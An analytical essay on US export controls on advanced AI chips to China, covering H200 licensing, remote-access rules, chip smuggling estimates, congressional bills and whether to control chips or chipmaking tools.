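### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. This was the first major restriction aimed at a chip whose main use was running models. In July the administration agreed to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

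Trump went further in December 2025, when he decided to allow sales of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) implemented this in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. The bandwidth limit suggests that officials had begun to consider inference as well as training.

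According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips and that exports would not delay those customers' orders. Brookings adds that sales to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and the government would collect 25% of the price.

These conditions protect American buyers but do little to preserve the American lead in compute. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. If China buys a unit that American firms would otherwise have bought, the ratio falls to 9 to 2, or 4.5 to 1. If the unit comes from spare production, the ratio still falls to 10 to 2, or 5 to 1, so nearly all of the change comes from China's gain.

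The H200 sale looks large on the total-compute view but small on a frontier view that treats a month as unimportant. If all of the nearly 900,000 chips that officials reportedly approved were H200s and reached China, they would add about a third to ChinaTalk's central estimate of the country's compute, enough for about a third more AI work. By the earlier formula for the capability lag, though, the lag of China's best models would shrink by only one to one and a half months.

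Most of those chips may not have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

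### Chips rented abroad

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

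A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed much of this gap. It requires a license if the seller knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The bureau also began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this second requirement.

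Twelve million TPP is only about 760 H100s. That many chips would need about 70 years to complete the example training run, but they could run about 7,600 AI workers. A limit this low fits the total-compute view better, because it makes little sense if the only worry is frontier training at a single site.

The rule adds up the chips in linked data centers. As written, it seems to let a Chinese company rent several hundred chips at each of many unlinked sites. Chips spread out this way would be useful mainly for inference. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point to another gap, since Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

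Even so, companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks paused loans for related projects. If the bureau rejects most applications, the rule could have a larger effect than the H200 decision, because China may get about a quarter of its compute from abroad.

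### Evidence of smuggling

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. This figure measures electrical power, not computing speed. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so 1.5 gigawatts of Blackwell chips would supply considerably more compute than 1.5 gigawatts of H100s.

The researchers keep most of their sources private, but they publish some trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because a legal sale through Malaysia also widens it. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped the server. The figures also include ordinary servers.

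The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. Licensed H200s had to pass through the United States, so they probably don't explain these shipments. Nanos and colleagues valued the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. The amount is uncertain, but smuggling on this scale must have weakened the controls considerably.

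*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia's Jensen Huang had admitted under oath that some of the company's chips ended up in China. Huang maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

### Bills in Congress

Huang's appearances before Congress gave new momentum to bills that lawmakers had been preparing for months. On December 8, House leaders included three of them in the annual defense bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

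The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export. The MATCH Act would press allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

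A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), would extend export controls to rented computing power. It has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The defense bill would similarly require the Commerce Department to license remote access. A future administration could reverse the November rule by itself, but it would need Congress to repeal either bill if it became law.

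### How one premise supports opposite policies

People who agree on what matters most in AI competition can still disagree about whether to sell chips.

| View | Belief that favors restrictions | Belief that favors sales |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | China lacks the compute to cross the decisive threshold | China has already crossed it |
| Total compute | Every chip adds to what China can do | Foreign revenue helps American companies build a larger lead |
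| Diffusion | American users need the scarce chips | Foreign users will come to depend on American technology |

Dario Amodei wanted strict controls and Jensen Huang wants sales, but both base their arguments on a threshold. If the threshold keeps rising, as CSIS expects, controls will become more useful over time, because China could have passed today's threshold and still fail to reach the next one.

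On the diffusion view, the case for keeping chips at home depends on whether they are scarce. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have given American buyers priority, but The Business Times reports that Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have it removed from that year's defense bill. The proposal would have helped most while demand exceeded supply, as it did through much of 2026. If chipmakers catch up with demand, sales to Brazil or India will do little to reduce the supply available to American firms.

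Chip sales to China are harder to justify on this view. China is a rival as well as a customer, and its government has shown that it will turn away American chips to protect its own industry. The United States can't gain much lasting influence over customers whose government limits their purchases. The argument for exports is stronger for countries with no large chip industry to protect.

### If superintelligence is not imminent

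Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that if superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate, the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce the rules. Brookings replied in February 2026 that this situation seemed unlikely, because it judged that scaling had stalled and that leading models had become hard to tell apart. In that case, it said, strict controls would make American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. Despite existing controls, Chinese developers were producing good models, including GLM-5, which Brookings said relied entirely on domestic chips.

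Events soon contradicted the claim of a plateau. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than six weeks after the commentary appeared, and METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but advocates of looser controls can't base their case on the claim that progress has stalled.

Lennart Heim's argument about total compute gives another reason for controls that doesn't depend on superintelligence. If models stopped improving, China would soon match the best American ones. The number of copies each country could run would then matter more, and so would the chips needed to run them. A plateau therefore weakens the case for controls based on frontier training but may strengthen the case based on total compute.

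Brookings is more persuasive on the value of a short delay. If AI spreads over decades, it hardly matters whether China reaches a given level a month later. But if new models keep bringing capabilities like Mythos's, even a month could give defenders time to repair some of their software. A government unsure which to expect might restrict the newest chips and sell older ones. This was roughly American policy in early 2026, though 900,000 older chips still provide a lot of compute.

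A long contest also gives China more time to build its own chip industry, which brings in the most common objection to controls.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Controls probably increase demand for Chinese chips. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which gains revenue and user feedback. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, American officials had accepted this drawback by early 2025, hoping to deny Chinese chipmakers foreign help and keep them too busy at home to export.

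So far, Chinese production has not grown enough to offset the lost imports. IFP estimates American production in 2026 at 43 to 111 times Huawei's. If American output grows 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 21 years to close even the 43-fold gap by tripling its output every year, or about eight years by quadrupling it. American growth may well slow, which would shorten both periods, but nothing in the current figures suggests that controls will backfire within the next few years.

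Some of Huawei's output also depended on foreign supplies that have since become harder to get. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through a proxy. It also had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, because newspapers reported American plans to restrict it six months before the restrictions began in December 2024. As these stocks run out, Chinese companies have to make both the processors and the memory themselves.

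When Washington offered China the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. This is evidence against a central argument for sales, that American chips would compete with Huawei's and slow its growth. If China will protect its chipmakers whatever the United States does, lifting controls can't do much to slow them. It might still supply Chinese developers with useful chips in the meantime, since Beijing has let some in.

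Manufacturing capacity, not demand, seems to be the main limit on Chinese chip production. Chinese developers are already short of chips and would buy more if domestic factories could make them. Extra demand can finance new factories, but those factories need tools that China has trouble buying or making.

### Chips and the tools that make them

Controls on chips take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking tools. A chip ban limits what a developer can buy this year, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many chips a factory can make for years afterward but does not affect chips already in use.

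Chipmaking tools are easier to control than chips in some ways. A smuggler can put a server on a plane and resell it to almost anyone, while an advanced lithography machine is enormous, has very few buyers and needs regular maintenance from specialists. But the United States can't control tools alone, because ASML is Dutch and another important supplier, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese.

Export restrictions have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Chinese factories use older machines to print one fine pattern in several passes, and each extra pass adds more chances for defects. *Silent Saboteurs* cites a press report that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, had raised the share of working chips on its Ascend line from 20% to 40% in about a year, which would have doubled the line's output of working chips without new machines.

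Such gains make maintenance important. In 2022 the United States required American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan let their companies keep servicing machines there. Those companies argued that if they stopped, trained Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and China would become independent of foreign suppliers sooner.

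The MATCH Act addresses this gap. Faisal reports that it would give allies 150 days to align their controls and that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong economic reason to resist. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former Biden administration official who says even the softened bill would stop exports of several critical tools that China can still buy.

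On the frontier view, someone who expects the decisive period to come before 2029 should care most about chips, rented access and smuggling, because new controls on chipmaking tools may take too long to matter. Someone who expects the contest to last into the 2030s should care more about tools, since China's own factories may supply most of its compute by then. A government could also combine tight controls on tools with generous sales of older chips, which would make sense if it values market share and worries little about China's present compute, but not if it thinks every chip matters.
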